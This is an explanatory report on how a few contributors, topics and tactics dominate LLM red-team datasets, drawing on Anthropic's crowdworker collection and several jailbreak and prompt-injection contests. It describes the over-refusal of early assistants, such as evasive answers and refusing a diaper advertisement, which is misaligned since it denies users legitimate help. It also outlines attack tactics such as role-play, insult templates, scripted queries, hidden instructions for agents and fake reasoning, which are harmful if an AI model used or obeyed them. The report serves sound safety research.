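# Concentration of attack styles and contributors in language model red-team datasets

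## What is a red-team dataset, and how does it end up training a model?

Red teaming a language model means trying to make it produce harmful output, to find its weaknesses and fix them. A red-team dataset is a released collection of these attempts, called attacks, usually with the model's replies and ratings of how each attack went. The people who write the attacks are called contributors, and they may be paid crowdworkers, competition entrants or members of an online forum. Researchers use these datasets to measure how easily a model can be made to produce harmful output, and developers use them to train models that produce it less often.

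In released red-team datasets, a few people often wrote most of the attacks, and a few topics and tactics make up much of the text. Concentration is the degree to which a small share of contributors, topics or tactics accounts for most of a dataset. How much it matters depends on how the attacks people write are used to train a model. The AI company Anthropic has documented this process in unusual detail for a dataset it collected between November 2021 and June 2022.

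### One conversation in Anthropic's collection

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The company asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It gave them a short list of example subjects and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one subject per conversation. Otherwise, the workers could do as they liked.

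A hypothetical worker decides to make the assistant help her cheat at a pub quiz. She first types a short description of her plan, then sends her first message. The interface shows her two replies, one offering practice questions and the other suggesting a place to hide a phone. She clicks on the second, more harmful reply, and the conversation continues from there. After about four exchanges, she stops and rates her own success from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). She then starts another conversation, normally on a new subject, and continues until she has finished a set of five, after which she may take on another set. She does not know which of several models she is talking to, because the software assigns them at random.

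Anthropic showed workers two replies because a language model answers the same message differently from one run to the next, so a second reply gave the worker a second chance to catch a bad one. Each click also recorded which reply was worse and which was better, along with the conversation so far. The company never defined "harmful" for its workers, so these labels reflected the workers' own judgment of what was harmful.

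### From clicks to a score

The comparisons went into a preference model, a model that learns from human comparisons to score replies. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain how. They started from an ordinary language model and fine-tuned it to read a conversation with a reply at the end and return one number, r. For two replies A and B to the same conversation, the difference between the numbers gives the probability that a person would prefer A:

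P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

In the quiz example, the worker picked the phone reply as the worse one, so training treats the practice questions as the better reply. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the usual training loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the preference model gave to the human choice. Suppose the model scores the practice questions at 1 and the phone reply at −1. The probability it gives to the human choice is then 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.12, the loss rises to about 2.13, and training adjusts the weights to reverse the order.

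The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the "better" reply need not be good. Late in a red-team conversation that has already gone wrong, both replies may be bad.

Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker had only the faintest preference and weighted the rest equally, so a contributor who supplied a hundred times as many comparisons had a hundred times the weight in the preference model's training. The main batch held 42,000 comparisons from red teaming and 44,000 from a parallel task, in which workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. A later batch added 2,000 and 52,000, respectively. The helpfulness comparisons were included because a model can score perfectly on harmlessness by refusing to do anything. The labels were noisy. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the company's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers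 only about 63% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%.

### From the score to a safer model

Anthropic used the preference model in two ways. One was rejection sampling, in which the assistant writes 16 replies to each message and the worker sees only the two that the preference model ranks least harmful. This doesn't change the assistant's weights. Terminology has since shifted, and Lambert calls this method best-of-N sampling, reserving "rejection sampling" for a procedure that also fine-tunes the model on the winning replies. Ganguli and colleagues found the models that used Anthropic's method the hardest to attack, though they attributed this partly to evasive answers.

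Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The assistant receives a prompt and writes a reply, the preference model's score serves as the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The full reward subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

total reward = r − λ × D

Here D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001, so low that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

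About 137,000 of the prompts for this stage came from the comparison data for the helpfulness and red-team tasks combined. A large language model wrote the other 369,000 after being shown about ten good human prompts. A crowdworker's phrasing can therefore affect the finished assistant through the conversations used to train the preference model to recognize bad replies, and through the prompts used to train the assistant itself. The machine-written prompts may also imitate that phrasing.

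Many of the early assistants gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues found this intuitive, because a flat statement of inability probably earns a very good score on a red-team prompt, and the model only has to classify the request as harmful to produce one. The collection method made the problem worse because workers picked the more harmful reply at every turn. The conversations therefore became more harmful and held almost no examples of a skilful answer to a bad request, such as one that explains the objection and tries to dissuade the person. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

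### Transcripts and preference pairs

This work produced two sets of files, which Anthropic publishes in the same repository. The first contains preference pairs for training a preference model. Each line holds two texts, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The second contains 38,961 red-team transcripts, one for each attack. Each record contains the conversation, the worker's plan and self-rating, the lowest score the preference model gave any of the assistant's replies, the assistant's size and type, and an anonymous number for the contributor.

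The pairs don't include that contributor number, so anyone measuring how many attacks each person wrote has to count transcripts, which overlap with the training data but are not identical to it.

Workers attacked four types of assistant in three sizes, but 17,739 attacks, or 46% of the total, targeted one of the twelve combinations. That assistant was a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a prompt asking for good behaviour. None of the other eleven received more than 3,081 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues say they needed about ten times as much data from this assistant because they trained their harmlessness preference model on comparisons from it alone. They had little choice of assistant, because the rejection-sampling and reinforcement-learning assistants could not be built until there was a preference model.

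This assistant's only protection was a set of 14 sample conversations, placed ahead of the user's message, in which an assistant behaved well. By the workers' ratings, it was no harder to attack than a plain language model given one sample conversation to show it the format. Nearly half of the dataset therefore records attacks on a weakly defended model, which presumably required less ingenuity than attacks on a current commercial system would.

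### Training on refusals directly

Refusal training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anthropic did this indirectly, without writing out the refusals the assistant should give. In the other common method, supervised training, developers pair each harmful prompt with a refusal and train the model to reproduce it word for word, without comparing responses or using a reward.

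Training sets can be simple to build. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal drawn at random from 20 stock sentences, most of them variations on "I can't assist with that." It also adds two harmless prompts from an existing safety dataset for each harmful one.

Because the refusals are so similar, the model has to learn when to refuse almost entirely from the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. It may therefore learn surface cues, which are words, phrases or formats that appear with harmful requests in the data but are not what makes them harmful. If most of the harmful prompts open the same way and none of the harmless ones do, a model can fit most of the data by reacting only to the opening.

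### Topics, tactics and two measures

The topic of an attack is the harmful content the contributor asks for, such as hate speech or weapons advice. The tactic is the way the contributor frames the request to get past a refusal. In the pub-quiz case, the topic is cheating however the worker asks. She might ask for help outright, which involves no tactic. She might use role-play, asking the assistant to play a crooked quizmaster reminiscing about old tricks, or she might bury the question in a request to edit a comic short story. The same role-play would work with a different topic if she asked the quizmaster to give away the ending of a detective novel. An attack may use several tactics or none, and one tactic can be used for many topics, so a dataset can cover many topics and still contain few tactics.

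An attack's effect is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that obtain a harmful reply. This figure means little without knowing who decided what counted as harmful. In Anthropic's collection, the attackers judged their own attacks and reported success about 35% of the time. When Ganguli and colleagues had three other people review 1,000 of the transcripts, agreement was modest, at 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure.

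Current work mostly uses another model to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) uses a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to label each reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, and counts the last two as successes for the attacker. A stricter definition of success would give lower numbers for the same replies. The paper notes that its scores come from this one judge rather than from each benchmark's own evaluator.

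A model that refuses everything has a low ASR, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Beyond Routine Compliance* uses 250 harmless prompts from a test called XSTest, which sit near the boundary of what a model should refuse, and identifies refusals with the same classifier. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives an example in which an assistant called SafeLM was asked to design an advertisement for diapers and declined, saying it would not help with anything about children's products. Some very harmful requests do mention children, so SafeLM seems to have responded to a surface cue, though one refusal can't prove it.

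### Kinds of dataset, and what developers use now

To build a crowdworker set, researchers pay people to attack a model. An early example is Bot Adversarial Dialogue, introduced in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020). It contains 5,784 conversations, about 5,000 of them for training. Workers chatted with a bot for 14 turns, tried to provoke it into saying something offensive, and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. The main product was a safety classifier, a separate model that monitors the conversation and, when it detects a problem, substitutes a stock reply or changes the subject. Anthropic's collection followed the same general plan with larger models and several times as many conversations.

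Competition sets come from contests in which entrants try to break a model's defences, typically for prizes or a place on a leaderboard. Sets mined from chat logs contain in-the-wild attacks, which users wrote on their own initiative and researchers later picked out of records of ordinary use. Prompt lists contain requests that researchers wrote by hand or generated with a language model, rather than taking them from live conversations. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets, found a trend towards fully synthetic (machine-written) sets and a clear lack of naturalistic ones.

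Training has changed in the same way. Lambert writes that most of the popular datasets for preference training are now synthetic. A strong model compares other models' outputs and picks the best one, as crowdworkers did in 2022. Human effort goes more into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. This describes preference data in general, of which safety data is one part. Some safety training has also moved earlier, into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of raw text. *Beyond Safe Data* adds regular passages of safety reflection at that stage. On one set of attacks, it reports an ASR of 2.92% for the resulting base model, compared with 9.89% without the passages and 1.01% with a variant of the method.

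The leading companies have not made public how much human preference data they still use or how many people it comes from. Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data and their methods for collecting it.

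## How can concentration in a dataset be measured?

A top share is the fraction of attacks that comes from the most prolific contributors. If 50 of the 300 contributors to a red-team dataset write 80% of the attacks, roughly the split that Ganguli and colleagues report for Anthropic's crowdworkers, the top share is 80%. This measure is easy to understand, but it depends on where the analyst sets the cutoff (here, after the 50th person), and it would still be 80% if one of the 50 had written half the dataset. The Gini coefficient and the effective number of contributors take everyone's output into account.

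### From a top share to an effective number

Calculating either measure exactly requires knowing how many attacks each person wrote. The simplest way to estimate it from the top share alone is to assume that everyone within a group wrote the same number. Each of the top 50 people would then have written 1.6% of the attacks, and each of the other 250 would have written 0.08%.

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, can also measure how unevenly attacks are distributed among contributors. The calculation orders contributors from least to most prolific and plots their cumulative share of attacks against their cumulative share of people. The plot is a straight diagonal when everyone writes the same number of attacks and a curve below that diagonal when they don't. The coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal, so it ranges from 0 for equal output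 to close to 1 when one person in a large group writes everything. If there are two groups and everyone within a group writes the same number of attacks, the coefficient is the less prolific group's share of people minus its share of attacks. Here, the less prolific group is 83.3% of the people and wrote 20% of the attacks, so the coefficient is 0.833 − 0.20, or about 0.63.

The effective number of contributors is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

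sum of squares = 50 × 0.016² + 250 × 0.0008² ≈ 0.013

effective number = 1 / 0.01296 ≈ 77

The sum of squares is the probability that two attacks picked at random were written by the same person, about 1.3% here. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity. Under the interpretation in *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition*, a result of 77 means that the dataset is as diverse as one in which 77 people each wrote the same number of attacks. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) places this measure in a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give rare categories. The family ranges from a plain count of people, which would be 300 here, to a measure that depends only on the largest share.

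People within a group don't all write the same number of attacks, and any inequality among them makes concentration higher than these estimates. For a fixed group total, the sum of squared shares is lowest when everyone's share is the same. So 77 is the highest effective number consistent with the 80% figure, and 0.63 is the lowest Gini coefficient. The second row of the table assumes that ten of the 50 people wrote half of that group's attacks. The third row returns to equal shares within each group, assumes a dataset of 38,961 attacks (the size of Anthropic's) and adds 300 people who wrote one attack each.

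| Case | Share of top 50 | Gini coefficient | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal output within each group | 80% | 0.63 | 77 |
| Ten people write half of the top group's attacks | 80% | 0.67 | 50 |
| Equal groups, plus 300 people with one attack each | 79% | 0.81 | 78 |

In the third case, the Gini coefficient jumps although the newcomers barely change the dataset. The coefficient measures inequality only among contributors, so it also gives a 0, meaning perfect equality, to a dataset that three people wrote in equal parts. The effective number is a better guide to how many people's habits a dataset reflects.

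### What repeat contributors do to statistics

One person's attacks tend to resemble each other, so the hundredth attack from the same worker adds less information than the first attack from a new one. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they run a trial on whole clinics, because patients at one clinic have a lot in common. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, describe the usual correction, the design effect. It is the factor by which clustering increases the sample size needed for a given precision. For clusters of equal size n:

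design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the intracluster correlation, the proportion of variation that comes from differences between clusters. When ρ is 0, attacks by the same person are no more alike than attacks by different people, and when it is 1, each person's attacks are identical on whatever the analyst is measuring.

Because contributors don't write equal numbers of attacks, n has to be replaced. For a simple average over all the attacks, the formula that Rutterford and colleagues give for unequal clusters amounts to replacing n with the total number of attacks times the sum of the contributors' squared shares. In the worked example, this is 38,961 × 0.01296, or about 505. Contributors wrote an average of 130 attacks each, but the average rises to about 505 when each contributor is counted once for every attack they wrote.

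With an assumed correlation of 0.05:

design effect = 1 + 504 × 0.05 ≈ 26.2

effective sample size = 38,961 / 26.2 ≈ 1,490

The 38,961 attacks therefore carry about as much information as 1,490 independent ones. An attack success rate of 35% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if authorship were ignored. Much of this loss of information would occur even without prolific contributors, because the effective sample size would be about 5,230 if all 300 people had written 130 attacks each.

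The correlation of 0.05 is illustrative, not measured from Anthropic's data, and the effective sample size depends heavily on it. A correlation of 0.01 would give an effective sample size of about 6,450, and 0.20 would give about 380. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations found in practice fall between 0.00 and 0.20, though the full range is very wide. The correlation also depends on what is being measured. Attacks from a worker who always asks about the same topic but succeeds only occasionally are highly correlated in topic but weakly correlated in success.

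Collecting more attacks from the same 300 people would barely increase the effective sample size. If they all doubled their output, it would rise only from 1,490 to about 1,515. Its upper limit, which recruiting new people would raise, is the effective number of contributors divided by the correlation, which is 77 / 0.05, or about 1,540.

Giving less weight to each attack by a prolific contributor recovers some of the lost precision. A second formula from Rutterford and colleagues gives an effective sample size of about 4,080 for this weighted analysis. However, if prolific workers are better or worse at attacking than others, the weighted average will differ from the unweighted one. Ganguli and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model with a separate baseline for each worker, and their main comparisons between assistants still held. None of these corrections measures how much a model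 learns from training on the attacks, because the design effect concerns only the precision of an estimate.

### Putting labels on topics and tactics

The same measures work for topics and tactics once every attack has a label. Unlike a contributor number, which records who wrote the attack, a topic or tactic label depends on the categories someone chose.

The most direct method is to have people read the attacks and tag them. In Anthropic's review of 1,000 transcripts, reviewers could choose up to two of 20 topic tags. The researchers drew up the list from published taxonomies of harm, industry moderation guidelines and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations, but reviewers still often chose "Other". A concentration measure counts "Other" as one topic, although it may contain dozens, and misses any distinction that the list doesn't make. Splitting "violence" into five tags,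 for example, would make the same dataset look less concentrated.

A language model can add to the list as it reads. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), a study of attacks found in chat logs, started with 35 tactics that researchers defined after reading about 200 prompts. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyse nearly 17,000 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote out the plain request and named the tactics used around it, whether listed or new, giving a definition and the relevant passage for each. This method can find tactics that nobody had thought to list, but the starting list still shapes what the model treats as a tactic. The list included asking politely and adding irrelevant demands about style, so a fairly ordinary request could be labelled with several tactics. Asking for new tactics also presumably encourages the model to find some.

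GPT-4 sometimes gave very different names to the same tactic, so *WILDTEAMING at Scale* merged tactics whose definitions had similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The paper clustered tactics using a similarity threshold of 0.75. If one attacker asks the model to play a crooked quizmaster and another asks it to play a crooked referee, the threshold determines whether these count as one tactic or two. Either choice is defensible, but a lower threshold merges more tactics and makes the dataset look more concentrated.

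Analysts apply similarity thresholds to whole attacks to find near-duplicates. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, a study of machine-written attacks, uses a threshold of 0.95, whereas *WILDTEAMING at Scale* counts an attack as unique only if its similarity to the others is below 0.75. If both studies used the same embedding model, a pair of attacks with a similarity of 0.85 would count as two unique attacks under Tava's threshold but as a duplicate under the other. They use different embedding models, so even the same threshold could give different results. Tava also uses embeddings to assign tactics, matching each successful attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions, or to "Other" if none is close enough. This method can therefore find at most eight kinds of attack, however varied the attacks are.

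Clustering can also start from the attacks themselves instead of a list. Ganguli and colleagues averaged a language model's internal embeddings over each transcript, reduced them to points on a two-dimensional map, and labelled the visible clusters by hand. They were surprised by some of the types of attack they found, including a small cluster of subtle attempts to elicit misinformation. The map is less suited to measuring each cluster's share of the dataset, because a person decides by eye where each cluster ends. The transcripts also include the assistant's replies, so two unrelated attacks may appear close together because the assistant refused both in the same words. *CoFiBreak* (2026) found that the distance between two embeddings mostly reflects what the attacker asked for and much less how they asked, which makes tactics harder to separate than topics.

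Some researchers calculate a single diversity score from the embeddings instead of using categories. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 such measures and note that they can give substantially different scores to the same data. They tested each measure on sets of 10,000 items, changing one property at a time: the number of categories (variety), how evenly the items were spread across them (balance), or how different the categories were from each other (disparity). Several measures did better on all three properties than the most popular one, the average distance between pairs.

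The average distance can rise only slightly when variety increases a lot. Suppose that items in the same category are identical and that any two categories are a distance d apart. The average distance is then d × (1 − the sum of squared shares). Going from 10 equal categories to 50 raises it by only 9%, from 0.90d to 0.98d, while the effective number rises from 10 to 50. But the effective number does not account for disparity, so ten versions of role-play get the same score as ten unrelated tactics.

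### Comparing datasets of different sizes

Larger samples contain more distinct tactics because rare ones have more chances to appear. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* found 2,526 and 3,903 distinct tactics in prompts from two separate chat logs, and 5,688 when the prompts were pooled. The study also compares tactic counts from these 16,854 prompts with counts from samples of 500 drawn from safety training sets, so part of any gap comes from sample size alone.

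Rarefaction, a method from ecology, removes this part of the gap by comparing samples of equal size. The analyst draws a random sample of n attacks from the larger dataset, counts the distinct tactics, repeats this many times and averages the counts. A formula in *How does variation in total and relative abundance contribute to gradients*, a paper on species diversity, gives the expected count without sampling. It takes the total number of tactics and subtracts each tactic's probability of being absent from a sample of n. *More Is Not More* (2026) uses rarefaction to correct for sample size when measuring the diversity of opinions written by language models.

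Suppose a dataset of 10,000 attacks contains 100 tactics, of which ten are common, with 910 attacks each, and 90 are rare, with ten attacks each. In a random sample of 500, each attack has a 95% chance of being left out, so each rare tactic has a chance of about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of disappearing. The sample would contain all ten common tactics and about 36 of the rare ones. With 46 tactics instead of 100, it would look much less varied than the full dataset, even though both have the same mix of attacks. Dividing by the number of attacks creates a larger distortion in the opposite direction, because the sample has about nine times as many tactics per attack. The effective number of tactics is about 12 in both, since rare tactics contribute almost nothing to the sum of squared shares.

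Sampling also has to account for who wrote each attack. In the worked example, 500 attacks picked at random from the 38,961 would come from about 130 people. If a separate collection of 500 attacks has only ten authors, some of the difference in variety between the two sets would come from the number of authors. Sampling contributors instead, and including all of their attacks, keeps each person's repetition in the sample.

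Rarefaction can't show how many tactics exist beyond those in the data. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) rejects it for estimating the true number of species in a population, arguing that some estimator without rarefaction will always have a lower average error. Comparing two datasets at a fixed sample size is a more modest use of rarefaction, but it still relies on the labels. Each time a tagger mistakenly gives an attack its own tactic, the count goes up by one, and rarefaction treats the error as a rare tactic.

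## Do a few people write most of the attacks, and why?

By Ganguli and colleagues' count, about 50 crowdworkers wrote about 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's dataset, an average of some 620 each. The other 250 or so wrote about 30 each.

The released transcripts include contributor numbers, so readers can recheck the 80% figure, calculate each person's exact share, and see what the most prolific people wrote about. The numbers run from 0 to 318, which allows for at most 319 people, five fewer than the company hired. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The transcripts also show whether each person came from Mechanical Turk or from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers.

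Anthropic learned much less about who these people were. It asked the workers to fill in a short anonymous survey, and 115 of the 324 did. Sixty of the respondents were women, 54 were men, and nobody was under 25. Ninety-four described themselves as white, ten as Black, three as Asian and one as Hispanic. About two-thirds had at least a college degree, twice the share in the US population.

The people who answered may have written very little of the dataset. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match them to attacks, and 209 workers didn't reply. It is possible, though unlikely, that none of the 50 prolific workers replied. Recruiting a more representative 324 people would not have solved the problem, since a small group of them would presumably still have written most of the attacks.

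### A core of regular workers

Bai and colleagues, who describe Anthropic's wider data collection, report that an even smaller group of roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. Their figure includes the helpfulness conversations, so it doesn't measure concentration in red teaming alone. It also doesn't independently confirm the 50-person figure, because the two papers draw on overlapping work by the same company.

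The researchers singled out those 20 or so people so they could judge the quality of the writing without reviewing everyone. They read the most prolific workers' conversations, looking for sophistication and variety, and drew up a list of "select" workers to keep. This group had around 30 people, about half from Upwork, who regularly received high-priority tasks. A wider pool of Mechanical Turk workers received tasks less often, mainly red-team ones, which may be why the red-team data has a core of 50 people instead of 20.

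The skew was therefore partly Anthropic's own choice. The method also favoured people who had already written many conversations, since a Mechanical Turk worker who had written only three, however good, would not have come up for review.

Pay also encouraged some people to write more attacks than others. On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so someone who worked twice as fast earned twice as much an hour. People could finish at least two sets an hour. But Upwork freelancers received $20 an hour regardless of how many conversations they finished.

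The two platforms had similar numbers of select workers, but those from Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons, or four to six times as many per person. Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to Mechanical Turk workers taking on more tasks and to a pay structure that encouraged quicker conversations. The comparison isn't an experiment, and the platforms may attract different kinds of people.

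Some people treating the task as a job could explain this concentration. The average member of the top 50 wrote 620 attacks, or about 124 sets. That work took no more than about 62 hours and, at Mechanical Turk rates, paid roughly $930 to $1,180, a modest side income over eight months. The average worker outside the group did about six sets.

Fixed sessions limit how much any one person can write. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants had 45 minutes each to attack a model and made 82 attempts in total, about four per person. At that rate, a dataset the size of Anthropic's would need about 9,500 people.

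### Templates and scripts

Paying by the set also rewards attacks that take little thought. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers used a template asking for an insult, with blanks for the target and the insult's first letter. With 24 targets and 26 letters, a worker could produce 624 attacks, about as many as the average member of the top 50 wrote. The researchers call this low-quality data and blame the incentive to finish as many tasks as possible in the time available. They warn users of the dataset that many such attacks are redundant but don't say how many there are.

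Prolific workers do not necessarily repeat themselves. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition, and they suspect that people who had done the task many times may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

Scripts allow much more repetition than templates. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 400 days of activity on Crucible, a free site where visitors try to talk language models into revealing hidden strings or breaking other rules. Visitors can type in a chat window or automate their attempts through a programming interface, which comes with sample code.

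A total of 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. The average was 128 attempts per user, but the median was 18, and one user made 37,698, or 17.6% of the total. That share alone limits the effective number of contributors to about 32, however evenly the other 1,673 users divided the rest. Without the top user, the average would still be 106, about six times the median, so the skew extends well beyond one person. The paper doesn't report whether the top user ran a script, but it seems unlikely that anyone typed that many attempts by hand.

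Mulla and colleagues classified 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated, using rules about speed and volume, a trained classifier and two language models as judges. In one of these sessions, a user's script made 614 attempts to access a hidden database table by varying a query, and only the last attempt worked.

The paper gives an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The first average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, automated sessions make up 4% of all sessions but account for roughly 63,000 attempts, or 29% of the total.

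Automation was associated with higher success as well as higher volume. Users eventually solved the challenge in 69.5% of the 347 cases where they used any automation, compared with 47.6% of the cases where they worked entirely by hand. People who can write a script may also be more skilled or persistent, so the gap doesn't show how much automation itself helped.

### Competitions for prizes

Crowdworkers paid per task might be unusual. Contest entrants tend to be more skilled, and they win money for successful attacks.

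In spring 2025, the company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest to break AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a calendar or a shop's ordering system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The paper doesn't break these down by contributor, but Gray Swan's results page (2025) gives scores for the top ten contestants. Those ten had 8,955 unique breaks between them, equivalent to about 14% of all successes, and won 31% of the $171,800 in prizes.

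The top ten's true share is probably higher. The first five all finished with exactly 924 unique breaks, in a contest with 968 possible pairings of a model with a target behaviour. The tie suggests they had reached a ceiling, beyond which repeating a success added nothing to the score.

A rule like that removes the reward for repeatedly attacking the same target, but it still rewards an entrant who finds one template and reuses it across hundreds of pairings. Prizes also encourage people to satisfy the judge by any means. When the goal was to make an agent speak French against its instructions, one entrant had it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times, and the automatic judge accepted the result.

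*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller figures from a three-week contest in indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an agent reads while working for someone else). The 464 entrants competed for $40,000 and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Attempts succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2% of the total.

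The paper describes the contributions as a Pareto distribution, in which a few people account for most of the total and many others contribute a little each. According to its appendix, the top 50 entrants, 11% of the field, made about 88% of the attempts and had about 88% of the successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with 80 for the other 414 entrants.

| Collection | Who | Share |
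|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team transcripts, 2021–22 | About 50 of 324 workers | About 80% of 38,961 attacks |
| Anthropic preference data, including helpfulness | Roughly 20 workers | About 80% of the data |
| Crucible, 2024–25 | One of 1,674 users | 17.6% of 214,271 attempts |
| Agent competition, 2025 | Ten of almost 2,000 entrants | At least 14% or so of 62,000 successes |
| Indirect prompt injection competition, 2026 | 50 of 464 entrants | About 88% of 271,588 attempts and of 8,648 successes |

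The pattern therefore holds among skilled competitors playing for money, and it was stronger in the 2026 contest than in Anthropic's crowdwork. The comparison is rough, because an attempt in the contest could be a quick draft, whereas Anthropic counted whole conversations. Outsiders can recheck Anthropic's shares but not the contest's, because the organisers published 95 attacks on one model and gave the full data only to government institutes in Britain and the United States.

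### Prolific and effective contributors

A person can write a great many attacks without being good at it. Ganguli and colleagues estimated each worker's effectiveness separately from their output, using their statistical model with a baseline for each worker (a mixed-effects model). In simplified form, it treats the result of an attack as a sum:

result = assistant + stated aim + platform + worker + chance

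The "assistant" term covers the type and size of the model under attack. The "stated aim" is a score for how harmful the worker's written plan sounded, and "platform" separates Mechanical Turk from Upwork. The "worker" term is each person's baseline, which measures how far their results are above or below average after adjusting for the other terms. The researchers fitted this statistical model twice, once to the workers' own success ratings and once to the preference model's lowest score for each conversation.

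Some workers were particularly effective at attacking the assistants and others were not, but this did not explain the differences between assistants. After statistical adjustment for worker effectiveness, larger assistants trained with reinforcement learning were still harder to attack than smaller ones, the other types still showed no clear trend with size, and rejection sampling still gave the most protection.

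The check doesn't show that the dataset is varied. If all 324 workers had used the same template, the comparisons between assistants might have held up just as well, but they would have applied only to that template.

The paper also leaves open whether the prolific workers were the effective ones. It ranks people by output in one chart and by ability in another, but doesn't link the two. Someone could check this using the released scores and contributor numbers. However, the preference model that scored the replies was trained on comparisons made by the same workforce, so the most prolific workers' ideas about harm influenced the scores used to measure everyone's effectiveness.

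*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) gives a different view of skill because its contest had only 11 challenges, so nobody could get ahead through volume. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 became active players. Most registrants never solved a challenge, though some may never have tried. More than half of the active players solved at least ten challenges. Thirty-nine people had their first success within an hour, while 68 took more than a day. The paper attributes this spread to differences in experience.

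Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results of the 2026 competition. Their figures show that those entrants were active, but not that they succeeded unusually often per attempt. The 50 people with the most attempts made about 88% of all attempts. The 50 people with the most successes, who may not be the same people, had about 88% of all successes, so the 50 most active people can't have had a larger share than that. Their success rate per attempt was therefore no higher than the overall 3.2%, allowing for rounding.

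Persistent people may take on harder targets, so a low success rate doesn't prove a lack of skill. On Crucible, the hardest challenge received 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and only 14 of the 311 people who tried it succeeded. Still, the simplest explanation for the top 50's many successes is that they tried far more often than anyone else.

### What one person can do to a dataset

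Heavy contributors can distort conclusions about which tactics work. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to tag the tactics (which they call strategies) in each submission, then grouped similar tags and reduced them to a list of 27. They used this list to label all the attempts, which averaged four tactics each, and ranked the tactics by success rate. Fake reasoning, written so that the agent might mistake it for its own, had the highest rate at 4.3%, and emotional manipulation had the lowest at 1.6%.

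The researchers warn that some entrants may have made many attempts with a single tactic, which would bias the counts. They removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but a copy with one changed character still counted as new. They weren't sure how to correct for repeated use of a tactic, so they made no further changes to the data.

The success rates of rare tactics are the easiest for one person to skew. These rates come from 1,152 attempts for emotional manipulation, 1,550 for switching languages and 2,297 for heavy repetition, while the average member of the top 50 made about 4,800 attempts. One unskilled entrant could therefore have supplied most of the evidence that emotional manipulation fails. Among the more common tactics, 24 of the 27 have success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, differences so small that a few people's habits might change their order. A separate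 baseline for each entrant, like the one Ganguli and colleagues gave each worker, would help to distinguish a weak tactic from a weak attacker if several people had used the tactic.

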